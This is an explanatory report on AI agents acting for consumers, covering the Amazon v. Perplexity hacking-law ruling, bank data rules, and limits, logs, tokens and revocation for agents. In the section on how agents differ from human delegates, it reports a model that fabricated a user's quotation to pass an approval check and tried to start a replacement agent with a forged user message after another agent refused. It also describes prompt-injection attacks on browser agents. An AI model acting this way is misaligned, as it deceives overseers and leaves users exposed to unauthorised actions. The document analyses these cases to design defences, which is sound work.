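Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They receive screenshots of Amazon's pages only after Amazon has sent those pages to the user. The court held that receiving screenshots and returning instructions didn't by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers.

Amazon could still argue that Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The court rejected this too. It considered the Assistant the user's tool, so the user was the one accessing the computers. The Assistant itself could not violate the CFAA either, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a human being or an organization. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

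The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping to commit it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The weak point in this reasoning is that Perplexity's servers work out each step on the page. The court observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on instructions from those servers and direction from the user, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon argued that servers giving such instructions aren't passive, but the court gave more weight to which computer sent the requests and who asked for the task.

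The ruling seems weakest on the California law, which covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed and defines access to include causing input to it. A company arguably does that when its servers direct software where to click. The court agreed that the state definition might be broader, but held that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

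### How *Power Ventures* differs

The Ninth Circuit didn't overrule *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the 2016 court mainly discussed authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself accessed Facebook. If a company itself accesses a service's computers, the *Power Ventures* rule still applies, and the service can revoke permission that the account owner has given.

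The court also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 lower-court decision about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than collect data, because it navigates the site and places orders. But as with the extension, its maker's servers don't communicate directly with the website.

An AI agent's legal position may therefore depend on whether its browser runs on the user's computer or in the developer's data center. The table covers cases where the account owner has consented and the service has told the developer to stop.

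| Helper | What connects to the service | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Power's computers, as the court assumed | Power was liable |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser | Perplexity is probably not liable |
| AI agent in its developer's data center | The developer's computers | Undecided, but *Power Ventures* may apply |

"Buy with Pro" would probably have been harder to defend than Comet. Perplexity placed "Buy with Pro" orders through accounts it managed, so it could hardly have argued that its customers were the ones accessing Amazon.

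Wilson Sonsini advises AI agent developers to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' websites. This gives developers an incentive to build agents that are harder for services to recognize. A service can easily recognize and supervise an agent that connects from its developer's servers under its own name, but the developer may be liable if the service objects. An agent that works inside its owner's browser looks like the owner to the service and carries less risk under the CFAA. Such an agent could still identify itself, but the ruling gives its developer no reason to make it do so.

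### The case for letting the user choose

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that an AI agent shopping at a user's direction acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). On that view, a user with an account can choose software to help them shop, and Amazon has no more right to approve that software than to approve the user's browser or a friend who sits at the keyboard.

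A right to refuse would also let a service protect its business at the user's expense. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reported Perplexity's claim that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads. Sponsored listings won't sway an AI agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable printer. Perplexity has an interest in this argument too, since it wants those shoppers to use Comet.

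The best argument for the user's side is that Amazon relied on a law against hacking. If Amazon's objection were enough to make the Assistant's access illegal, any website could make using a rival's software a possible crime by sending a letter. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, agreed with the court that users operate the tool. A service that dislikes the tool would still have other ways to respond.

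### The case for letting the service refuse

Amazon stores its customers' addresses, payment details and order histories on its own computers, and has to deal with the consequences if something goes wrong. Kaba cited security reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. In one test, Comet visited a malicious website linked from an obvious phishing email and prompted its user for banking login details. Kaba also complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe.

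A user who accepts these risks may not understand them, and an attack could also cost Amazon money. In its later request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against harmful AI agents, as MLex (2026) reported. A user might choose a bad agent once, but Amazon might see that agent's fault across thousands of accounts and be able to stop it.

This is a better argument for requiring an AI agent to identify itself than for banning it. If Amazon knew which orders came from Comet, it could watch for unusual purchases, ask for extra confirmation or suspend the software during an attack, and users could otherwise keep using it. But the agent's developer would have to trust Amazon not to use the same information to exclude a competitor.

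Amazon's complaint about the quality of shopping is weaker. Kaba wrote that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and didn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. The Ninth Circuit replied that customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for a poor experience.

The judges also found little evidence that the Assistant posed a security risk to Amazon. This means only that Amazon hadn't proved enough for an emergency order, and the evidence may change. Bristows, a British law firm, wonders in its commentary *Agentic AI* whether the judges would have seen the risk differently if the June hearing had come after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

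### What Amazon can still do

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let the Assistant in. Amazon can keep trying to detect and block it, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms already require AI agents to identify themselves.

A service can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ probably didn't violate the CFAA by copying public profiles from LinkedIn. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban. Ropes & Gray regards this as a warning to AI companies.

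Terms of service primarily bind the people who accept them, so Amazon's customers may be exposed to legal claims. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue users, since the court has identified them as the ones who access the site. Suing customers would be unusual for a retailer, and Amazon could more easily suspend their accounts, if its terms allow this.

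Calling the AI agent the user's tool could also affect who pays for its mistakes. A bank could cite the ruling to argue that when an AI agent makes a debit payment, its user has started that payment. The court tried to prevent such uses of the ruling by limiting it to the word "access" and to the Assistant's behavior on Amazon, adding, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

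The court left several other matters open:

- **Other claims against Perplexity.** Wilson Sonsini mentions interference with Amazon's computers or business relationships, and a copyright law that forbids people to bypass technical protections. Perplexity's 24-hour workaround might matter more under these than it did under the CFAA.
- **More independent AI agents.** The Assistant acts on a user's request. A court might be less willing to treat software as the user's tool if it decides for itself to visit a store weeks later.
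- **The developer's role.** Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a developer does to help users, with no clear line at which it becomes responsible. internetcases draws a similar lesson from *Aereo*, a case about a company that retransmitted television broadcasts. A company that builds a system for one legally risky purpose may be responsible even if a customer presses the button.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. A trade group for software companies supported the request in a brief arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on September 10, leaving the ruling in place.

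The August decision sent the case back to the lower court. It concerned only the temporary injunction, so Amazon could still try to win the underlying case with more evidence about how the Assistant works. The decision binds federal courts in the western states, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it.

### Bank data and the consumer's "representative"

Amazon has no general duty to admit a customer's chosen helper. Banks sometimes must accept one, such as a helper with a valid power of attorney, and a federal law on financial data may give customers a broader right to involve a helper.

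Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires banks and other financial companies to give consumers information about their own accounts on request, subject to CFPB rules. The act defines a consumer as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. If a budgeting app counts as a customer's representative, the bank has to answer the app's request as if the customer had made it.

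The CFPB took this view in a rule it issued in October 2024. The rule let a company request a customer's data if the customer had signed an authorization and the company had agreed to certain limits. The company could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer wanted, and it had to ask for permission again after a year. Banks could refuse a request on security grounds, but they couldn't charge for the data.

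A Kentucky bank called Forcht and two banking associations sued to stop the rule. They and the companies that use bank data disagree about the word "representative":

- **The narrow reading.** Agents and trustees owe legal duties to the people they act for, such as loyalty. "Representative" appears in the same list, so it should mean someone with similar duties, such as a guardian. A company that merely has a customer's permission to collect data doesn't qualify.
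- **The broad reading.** Congress had already listed agents and trustees, so "representative" must add something. A company that the customer has authorized to request data is representing the customer for that purpose.

Both readings are ordinary ways to interpret a statute. The narrow reading protects customers from companies that would use their data for other purposes, but it also lets banks keep out competitors. The broad reading gives customers more choice, but their protection then depends on the conditions attached to the authorization.

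In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB told the court that its own rule was unlawful. It later decided to rewrite the rule, and that August it asked the public who should count as a representative and whether banks should be able to charge fees. In October 2025, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. The largest banks had been due to comply in 2026.

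Under the 2024 rule, a company running an AI agent could have qualified by getting the customer's authorization and accepting the same limits as any other company. The narrow reading might require it to first take on duties like those of an attorney-in-fact, which few technology companies would want.

Even the broad reading covers only information. The 2024 rule would have let a company collect a customer's balances, past transactions and the account details needed to set up a payment, but it didn't require the bank to let that company operate the account. A bank might have had to show an AI agent the customer's bills, but it could still have refused to let the agent pay them.

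## Which limits, logs and revocation methods work for AI agents

A bank that lets an AI agent pay bills will need ways to limit it, see what it did and stop it. Existing arrangements for human helpers offer about ten such methods. Software enforces some of them, but others work only because the delegate is a person with common sense and something to lose.

### How AI agents differ from human delegates

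Human delegates respect many unstated limits. An assistant with permission to delete mail knows not to delete a letter from the owner's lawyer, and a daughter carrying her father's card knows not to buy him a second freezer he doesn't want. AI models respect many such limits too, but owners may find it harder to predict when a model will break one than when a person will.

Human delegates also fear the consequences of misconduct. An assistant who snoops can lose the job, and a representative payee who steals benefits can go to prison, but neither threat works on software. On the other hand, an AI agent has little reason to enrich itself, because it has no debts to pay and no relatives to favor. Many rules on powers of attorney, such as the limit on gifts, exist to stop human helpers from doing that.

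When AI agents overstep, it can look more like overeagerness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI developer's safety report on its model Claude Fable 5.1, describes cases from the company's own use of the model. In one, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user agreed to it. In another, a second AI agent refused to post a code review because the order came from a fellow agent, not the user. The model then tried to start a replacement agent with a message claiming to be from the user, but a safety filter blocked it. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

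AI agents also work faster than people, and a user may run several copies at once, all with the same weaknesses. A scammer has to fool human assistants one at a time, and some will be suspicious. But as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and, if the trick works, control every AI agent that summarizes it.

### Prompt injection as a test of limits

A successful prompt injection makes an AI agent act against its owner while its credentials remain valid. Any limit on an agent can therefore be tested by asking what it would still prevent if an attacker were choosing the agent's actions.

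Developers have made such attacks much harder. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 situations that contained planted text, with ten attempts at each. About 3% of the attempts succeeded without safeguards, across 10 of the situations, and none succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an equally good result for another Anthropic model, which also depended on the safeguards.

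Real attackers may do better than this. The testers developed their browser attacks against an older model, whereas a criminal can keep adjusting the text until something works. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker that had practiced on the same scenarios succeeded in about 13% of its attempts, even with a detector for planted text switched on. OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

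An AI agent puts the most data at risk when it runs in the owner's logged-in browser. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a security blog post, describes a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but in four of the seven, text planted on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. A malicious recipe page might then expose the owner's bank balance.

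The acceptable success rate for prompt injection depends on what the agent can access. An owner might tolerate a 3% risk for an agent whose card holds $50, but not for one that can empty a savings account.

### Ten mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Best human example | What it assumes about the delegate | What must change for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Gmail delegate | One person uses the name | Identify the software, the company that runs it and each copy |
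| View-only access | IRS Form 8821 | Won't misuse what they read | Hide reset links and codes, and limit where the agent can send data |
| Acts always excluded | Gmail's block on changing the owner's password | Little, if software enforces the block | Add acts that people avoid without a rule, such as paying a stranger |
| Spending caps | Carer card | Little, because the bank declines the purchase | Apply one total to all copies |
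| Drafts for approval | An accountant prepares a tax return and the owner signs it | Asks seldom and describes the matter honestly | Show the real details and take approval directly from the owner |
| Expiry | One-year French mandate | Works at a steady human pace | Use credentials that last minutes or hours |
| Notices to the owner | FranceConnect's notice at each login | Logs in seldom | Report risky events, where the agent can't delete the notice |
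| Audit logs | Exchange's mailbox log | Acts slowly enough for someone to review | Sort the entries automatically and record what the agent had read |
| Revocation | Removing a Gmail delegate | Does little before it takes effect | Stop all copies and pending actions at once |
| A person who answers for the delegate | The référent at a French help office | Responds to supervision and discipline | Choose someone who can stop the agent, and decide who pays |

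Spending caps and blocked actions work for AI agents with almost no changes if the bank or website enforces them. A bank declines a $900 purchase that exceeds a carer card's cap, whether the attempt is careless or dishonest and whether a person or software makes it. Separate identities also work for agents, although a separate identity doesn't block any action by itself. The other mechanisms need more adaptation before they suit agents.

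A limit that exists only as an instruction or a legal duty does not hold against prompt injection. A power of attorney can forbid gifts, and most people who hold one will obey because they understand the rule and could be sued. A hijacked AI agent would follow the attacker's text instead. OpenClaw's "hard blocks" have the same weakness when they are only sentences in the model's instructions.

### Caps, blocked actions and read-only access

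Running many copies of an AI agent can defeat a spending cap. Ten copies that share one carer card are limited by its balance, but if each has its own card token with a $200 limit, they can spend $2,000 between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that checks each transaction against a per-transaction limit and a limit on the total. The system sets aside part of the total before it issues a single-use credential, so that two copies can't both spend the last $200. It uses the same record of permissions for human delegates and AI agents.

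Deciding which actions to allow is harder. An AI agent can do so many things that listing every permitted one is infeasible, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026). The paper suggests reusing existing permissions, for example by letting an employee's AI assistant open the documents that the employee can open. This saves work but gives the assistant access to much more than its task requires. A short list of forbidden actions would be a useful addition. For a personal account, it might include changing passwords, adding payees, appointing other delegates and deleting records.

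Read-only access is less safe for an AI agent than it looks. The IRS lets taxpayers use Form 8821 to authorize almost anyone to view their tax records, because reading changes nothing. But an AI agent may read text planted by an attacker. If the agent can also use the web, that text could cause it to open a web address with the owner's data written into it, which would send the data to the attacker. Read access to a whole inbox also exposes password-reset links.

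Limiting what an agent can see helps with both problems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions as specific as read access to certain rows of a database. For an inbox, the equivalent might be access to a folder that holds only bills. Email services could build this fairly easily, since Outlook already lets owners set access for each folder.

### Approvals and notices

An AI agent might ask for approval 50 times a day, while an accountant may need a client's signature on only one tax return a year. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) warns of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without properly reading the request. It suggests using fixed rules for routine actions and asking the owner only about unusual or sensitive ones.

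Approval also has to come directly from the owner. Anthropic's model passed an approval check with a made-up quotation because the check relied on the model to report what the user had said. A bank could avoid this by asking the owner in its own phone app, which the AI agent can't access. The app should show the amount and payee from the bank's records, not the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent could describe a transfer to a criminal as the gas bill.

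AI agents can also trigger too many notices. FranceConnect notifies the account owner each time someone connects, which works when a helper logs in twice a month. An AI agent that checked for new bills every hour would trigger about 720 notices a month, and the owner would soon ignore them. Notices about a new payee, a first payment to a shop or a change to a limit would be more useful. They shouldn't go only to an inbox where the agent can delete them.

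### Can anyone review the logs?

An AI agent that acts once every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour. An owner who spent ten seconds on each log entry would need two hours to review them. Nobody will keep that up for long, so software has to pick out the entries that matter. Anthropic used automated monitoring to find its cases of workarounds, which shows that a developer can monitor agents this way on a large scale. But that monitoring reviews actions afterward, and a family has nothing like it. Some logs also have gaps when activity is high. Exchange, for example, stops recording mail access in very busy mailboxes.

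Investigators may not be able to tell what went wrong from an ordinary log, even a complete one. The log might show that an AI agent with valid permission paid $180 to a new account, but to recognize an attack, an investigator also needs to see the message the agent read just before the payment. The log should also record whether the owner's approval came from the owner's phone or was only reported by the agent.

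A log that identifies an AI agent only by its product name may be misleading, because the underlying model can change during a task, whereas a human assistant remains the same person. When certain filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions where this switch had occurred.

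### How much can happen before revocation takes effect?

Suppose an AI agent can make payments of up to $200 each, sends one every ten seconds and keeps its access for an hour after the owner removes it, which is the time Google allows for ending Gmail sessions. In that hour the agent could send 360 payments worth $72,000, and five copies could send $360,000, though the account would usually run out of money first. A single cap of $500 a month across all the copies would limit the loss to $500, however slow the revocation was. For payments, a total cap therefore matters more than quick revocation. A spending cap can't protect private messages, which the agent could copy in minutes.

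Short-lived credentials limit the delay between revocation and loss of access. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026), AI agents get keys with two time limits that depend on how far the owner trusts the agent. One ranges from six hours for the least trusted agents to one day for the most trusted, and the other from five minutes to two hours. The owner doesn't have to renew permission that often, because the permission can last a year, like a French mandate, while the software keeps fetching new keys under it. Once the owner cancels the permission, the agent can't get another key.

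A service can also avoid giving the AI agent a reusable credential. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes designs in which an intermediary holds the owner's credentials, checks each request against the permission and carries out the action itself. To stop the agent, the owner tells the intermediary to refuse its requests. But someone who broke into the intermediary could reach every account it serves.

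AI agents can pass work to other agents, which makes revocation even harder. The survey describes a system called VERA, in which an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. This prevents one person from ending access that another person authorized. But if a husband and wife have both authorized an AI agent to use a joint account, the husband might not be able to stop it until his wife also revokes her permission.

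### Who answers for the agent?

In an organization, Microsoft's sponsor or the French référent can disable a delegate and has a professional duty to pay attention. A family's AI agent has only its owner to do this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a technical record that ties each agent to a responsible human. In its example, a user lets her AI agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period.

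Such a record would help a service that needs to contact Alice. But it gives the developer no reason to fix the AI agent, because it lists Alice as responsible, and she would probably lose the money anyway. The developer is often the better party to hold responsible for software faults, since it can correct them in every copy. South and colleagues mention a case that Air Canada lost after denying responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. That chatbot was the company's own, so the case doesn't settle what a developer owes to an owner whose AI agent pays the wrong person.

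### South and colleagues' three credentials

South and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms in one proposal, which extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on it. A service would be able to check that its visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person and that this person has allowed the action. The information would come in separate tokens:

- **The user's ID token** identifies the owner. Login providers such as Google already issue these.
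- **The agent-ID token** identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **The delegation token** connects the other two and states what the agent may do. The owner signs it. It should specify conditions such as an expiry time or an address where services can check for revocation, and it can include an address for log records.

The owner would first log in and register the AI agent with the login provider, then issue the delegation token. A bank would check all the tokens before acting on the agent's request. Because the permission is separate from the agent's identity, the owner could presumably cancel one permission and keep using the agent elsewhere.

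A service might want to know an agent's limitations. In one example, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient-records portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it everything a doctor would see, including a specialist's video. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records. It adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. If the agent's credential had stated that it couldn't process video, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

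South and colleagues also want owners to set permissions in plain language without relying on the AI agent to obey them:

1. The owner writes what the agent may do, such as work on files for "projectAlpha" but not open financial folders.
2. An AI model turns this into formal rules that list the permitted and forbidden folders.
3. The owner reviews the rules, corrects them and approves them.
4. Ordinary software enforces them.

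The rules mainly limit what the AI agent can use, not which tasks it may perform. Software can easily check whether a folder is on a list, but it can't easily check whether an action is part of "preparing a report". Even if an attacker tricks the agent, it can't open a folder that the rules exclude.

### Objections and later proposals

Translating the owner's words into rules is the most fragile part of the proposal. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misread an instruction and that the owner may miss the error, especially in a long list of rules. An attacker could also try to influence the rules while the model is writing them. Rules also go out of date: in the example above, the model blocks a folder called "financials2023", and a rule naming only that folder wouldn't cover one created the next year. South and colleagues left testing these translations to future work.

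Valid credentials also don't show whether an attacker has taken control. A hijacked AI agent would present the same three tokens, and they would pass every check. The scope in the delegation token protects the owner, provided the service enforces it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a complementary proposal that traces the deeper problem to the AI model, which receives tool descriptions and user instructions as the same kind of text, though they carry different risks. The proposal also shows formally that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

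Having a login provider handle every check also raises a privacy concern, because the provider could see which services a person's AI agent visits, such as a bank or clinic. The owner might also have to sign in separately to authorize the agent at each service. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can show without involving a central provider each time. The agent could reveal only the facts a service needs, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, including revocation.

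Standards bodies have taken up the subject but haven't settled on a design. South's later white paper for the OpenID Foundation identifies consent fatigue and delegation through several AI agents as needing attention. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project for the US standards institute NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked for comments by April 2 on identifying AI agents, delegating access, keeping audit records and preventing prompt injection, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. This was a consultation, so it gave banks and websites nothing to adopt yet.

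### A forged notice from the electricity company

To see how these mechanisms work together, imagine an AI agent that pays a family's bills. It can read and delete the owner's email, use the owner's card and make transfers from a bank account that holds $6,000. The family pays about $180 a month for electricity by bank transfer and everything else by card. The owner then receives an email, apparently from the electricity company, with a new account number and a request for this month's $180 plus an "overdue balance" of $1,400.

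An email can mislead an AI agent with a false fact that matters to a job the agent already has, as fake invoices fool human bookkeepers. A filter that looks for planted instructions might let the email through because it contains none. A careful bookkeeper would check the invoice by calling the company on the number from an old bill. A well-designed agent might also check, but the owner shouldn't have to depend on it.

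The table shows what each protection would do on its own.

| Protection | What happens | Most the owner could lose to this email |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent transfers $1,580 | $1,580 |
| Separate identity for the agent | The bank records that the agent made the transfer | $1,580 |
| Permission that expires after an hour | The agent pays within the hour | $1,580 |
| Cap of $250 a month on transfers | The bank refuses $1,580, but the agent can still send a smaller amount | $250 |
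| Approval of each transfer in the bank's app | The owner sees a new account and an unusual amount | Nothing, if the owner refuses |
| Only the owner can add payees | The bank refuses the transfer | Nothing, unless the owner adds the account |
| Card token for the electricity company only, with no bank access | The agent can't pay the new account | Nothing |

If the electricity company accepts cards, the simplest solution is to take away the AI agent's bank access. Otherwise, the owner should control the list of payees, which takes little effort because suppliers seldom change their accounts. The owner might still add a criminal's account if the agent, in good faith, passes on a false notice that the company's account has changed. The bank could warn the owner that the account is new and suggest calling the company.

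South and colleagues' delegation token would help only if its rule were specific enough. Under a rule such as "pay the electricity company up to $250 a month", the bank might not be able to tell that the new account belonged to someone else. The bank could refuse the payment if the rule included the company's existing account number.

If the email also contained hidden instructions that took control of the agent, the criminal could try to take the whole $6,000. The transfer cap would still limit the loss from the bank account to $250 a month. The payee list is more vulnerable, because the agent can read the owner's mail. If the bank confirms new payees with an emailed code, or lets customers reset their password by email, the agent could use the code or reset link to act as the owner. The bank needs to confirm such changes with a passkey or in an app on the owner's phone. The criminal could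 also spend money through the card, unless the agent has only tokens restricted to the family's usual suppliers.

After the transfer, the remaining mechanisms can only reduce the damage. An alert on the owner's phone might arrive in time for the owner to cancel a pending payment. Revoking the agent's access would prevent a second payment next month, but the owner would have to check that the agent hadn't saved the false account number before restoring access. A good log would link the payment to the email and show whether any other bills were affected. Without the stronger limits, the owner would probably bear the loss under the rules for debit payments.

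These protections depend on the owner recognizing suspicious requests. A father with dementia might approve anything that appeared on his phone. The bank could instead send requests for new payees to his daughter, who holds his power of attorney, and let the AI agent pay only those she has approved.

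## Why consumer services rarely offer delegate access to AI agents

The family in that example would need a bank that gives an AI agent its own limited access. Few consumer services seemed to offer this by December 2026, and the largest US banks were adding restrictions. Some companies have given reasons for keeping AI agents out. Other possible reasons, such as protecting advertising income, are suggested by critics or inferred from what the companies stand to lose.

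### What owners can give an AI agent

With delegate access, an account owner could add an AI agent under its own identity, limit what it can do and remove it without changing a password. Big banks offer only part of this. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Customers can still give certain financial-data companies read-only access.

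Mills reports that most banks allow AI agents the same read-only access they already give budgeting apps such as Quicken, or are moving toward it. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the largest US banks turn away AI agents that use a customer's login.

The table shows the closest option at several services.

| Service | Closest option for an AI agent | What it lacks |
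|---|---|---|
| Personal Gmail | App authorization, or possibly delegate access | Limits to certain folders or correspondents |
| Amazon | The owner's login, which Amazon has tried to stop an AI agent from using | A separate identity and any limits |
| Citi | Read-only access through certain companies | Payments and transfers |
| IRS | Form 8821, naming the company that runs the AI agent | Permission to file or negotiate |
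| Robinhood | A separate trading account and a virtual card | Privacy for the owner's other accounts |

App authorization comes fairly close to delegation, but it works only where a service has built functions for outside programs. A bank may have built one for viewing a balance but not one for paying a bill.

Card tokens for AI agents let an agent pay a shop, but they don't give it access to the owner's account there. To check an old order or arrange a return, the agent may still need the owner's login.

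### Robinhood's accounts for AI agents

Robinhood, a US brokerage app, offers something much closer to delegate access. In May 2026, it began letting customers connect outside AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use other programs (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens and funds a separate trading account, and the agent can trade only with that money. The customer gets a phone alert for every trade, can watch a live feed of the agent's activity, and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

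Customers can also give an AI agent a virtual credit card with its own number and a spending limit. They can choose to approve each purchase, and can delete the card without affecting their main one.

Suppose a customer has $50,000 at Robinhood and moves $1,000 into the AI agent's account. A hijacked agent could lose the $1,000 on bad trades but couldn't trade with the other $49,000. However, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the account numbers, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, so a hijacked one could leak them.

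Finder, a comparison site, notes that Robinhood was also still introducing approvals for individual trades by outside AI agents, and that not all customers had them.

Robinhood makes customers responsible for their AI agents' trades and says it doesn't supervise or audit the agents. If a trade or payment looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. Robinhood's announcement doesn't explain how staff would see instructions the customer typed into another company's chat window. It promises help with disputes but doesn't promise a refund.

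There are other exceptions. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* contrasts some smaller US banks with giants such as JPMorgan, although giving an AI agent access doesn't necessarily mean giving it a separate identity. News coverage has concentrated on banks and Amazon, so airlines, utilities or small shops may have arrangements that few people have noticed.

### Cost and low demand

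A service may not want to pay for a feature that few people would use. Few patients register a caregiver even when a hospital's portal allows it, which supports this explanation. But Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan gave other reasons for their restrictions, so it is only an inference that low demand influenced them.

Gmail offers evidence against the idea that consumers don't use delegation. When Google extended the feature to its phone apps in July 2026, it included personal accounts as well as those of paying organizations. It would have had little reason to include personal accounts if it thought nobody used the feature.

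People may also be more willing to set up separate access for an AI agent than for a relative. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents in the four months since launch. Robinhood describes these early customers as "tech-savvy", and the figure doesn't show how many use the accounts regularly. Still, a separate account let them give software a fixed sum to trade with, which they couldn't do by sharing a password. Caregivers who registered for a patient portal, by contrast, often got nothing they didn't already have.

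Cost probably explains why services delay offering delegate access to AI agents better than it explains why they refuse to. JPMorgan says it won't let outside AI agents in until it finishes building tools to protect customers.

### Who takes the blame

Albu reports that Bank of America is restricting AI agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorize. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working with AI agent providers to make sure customers can trace any funds an agent has moved.

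If a bank put an AI agent on a list of approved delegates and a criminal then hijacked the agent, the customer could argue that the bank had vouched for it, which could make the bank's position worse. Banks find the law unclear. According to Albu, officials also think it may need clarification, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

However, a bank that refuses delegate access still faces these disputes, because some customers share their passwords anyway. The bank then has to show that the customer authorized a disputed transfer. With a recorded permission to pay one supplier up to $250 a month, the bank could more easily show that the customer authorized a payment within the limit, and the customer would be protected from a payment above it.

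Robinhood instead gave AI agents access and left customers responsible for the losses. Banks may find that harder because, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports, regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair.

Liability is also a weak explanation for why personal email services rarely offer delegate access to AI agents. A delegate who sends a foolish message may embarrass the account owner, but the mistake seldom costs the provider money.

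### Fraud checks

Banks look for signs that someone other than the customer is using an account, and an AI agent produces many of them. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) quotes two industry leaders who said banks hadn't built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Other services have similar trouble with shared logins. Google warns that Gmail may temporarily lock an account if several people in an organization sign in to it from different places.

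Some banks have seen AI agents phoning call centers or taking actions that their users didn't seem to have requested, according to Mills. JPMorgan has warned that "rogue agents" could number in the thousands. But Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside AI agents, told Mills it hadn't observed any rogue ones on its platforms, so at least some of the restrictions are precautionary.

These are good reasons to block AI agents that use the owner's login, but poor reasons to refuse them a separate one. A bank that gave an AI agent its own credential wouldn't have to guess from typing speed whether a customer or a program was using the account. It would still have to limit the agent's payments in case an attacker took control of it.

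### Rules that assume a human delegate

Some existing rules clearly exclude software. A card issuer typically asks for an authorized user's date of birth, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires the delegate to be a person or a legal entity, and the IRS accepts only individuals as representatives on Form 2848.

Gmail's rules are less clear. Google describes a delegate as "someone" who handles mail for the owner, and tells the owner to enter the email address of "the person you want to add". But its instructions don't forbid software, and they mention automated processes that access a mailbox. The owner of a personal account could try to add an AI agent's address, but the agent would need a Google Account to accept the invitation.

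Mills reports that most banks' guidelines require customers to log in to their own accounts, and a Chase spokesperson said customers shouldn't give their username and password to anyone. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that customers who give an AI agent their password are breaking their bank's terms. A daughter who logs in as her father breaks the same kind of rule. These rules ban impersonation, but they don't settle whether an AI agent with a separate identity would be acceptable. Citi goes further and specifically excludes outside AI agents.

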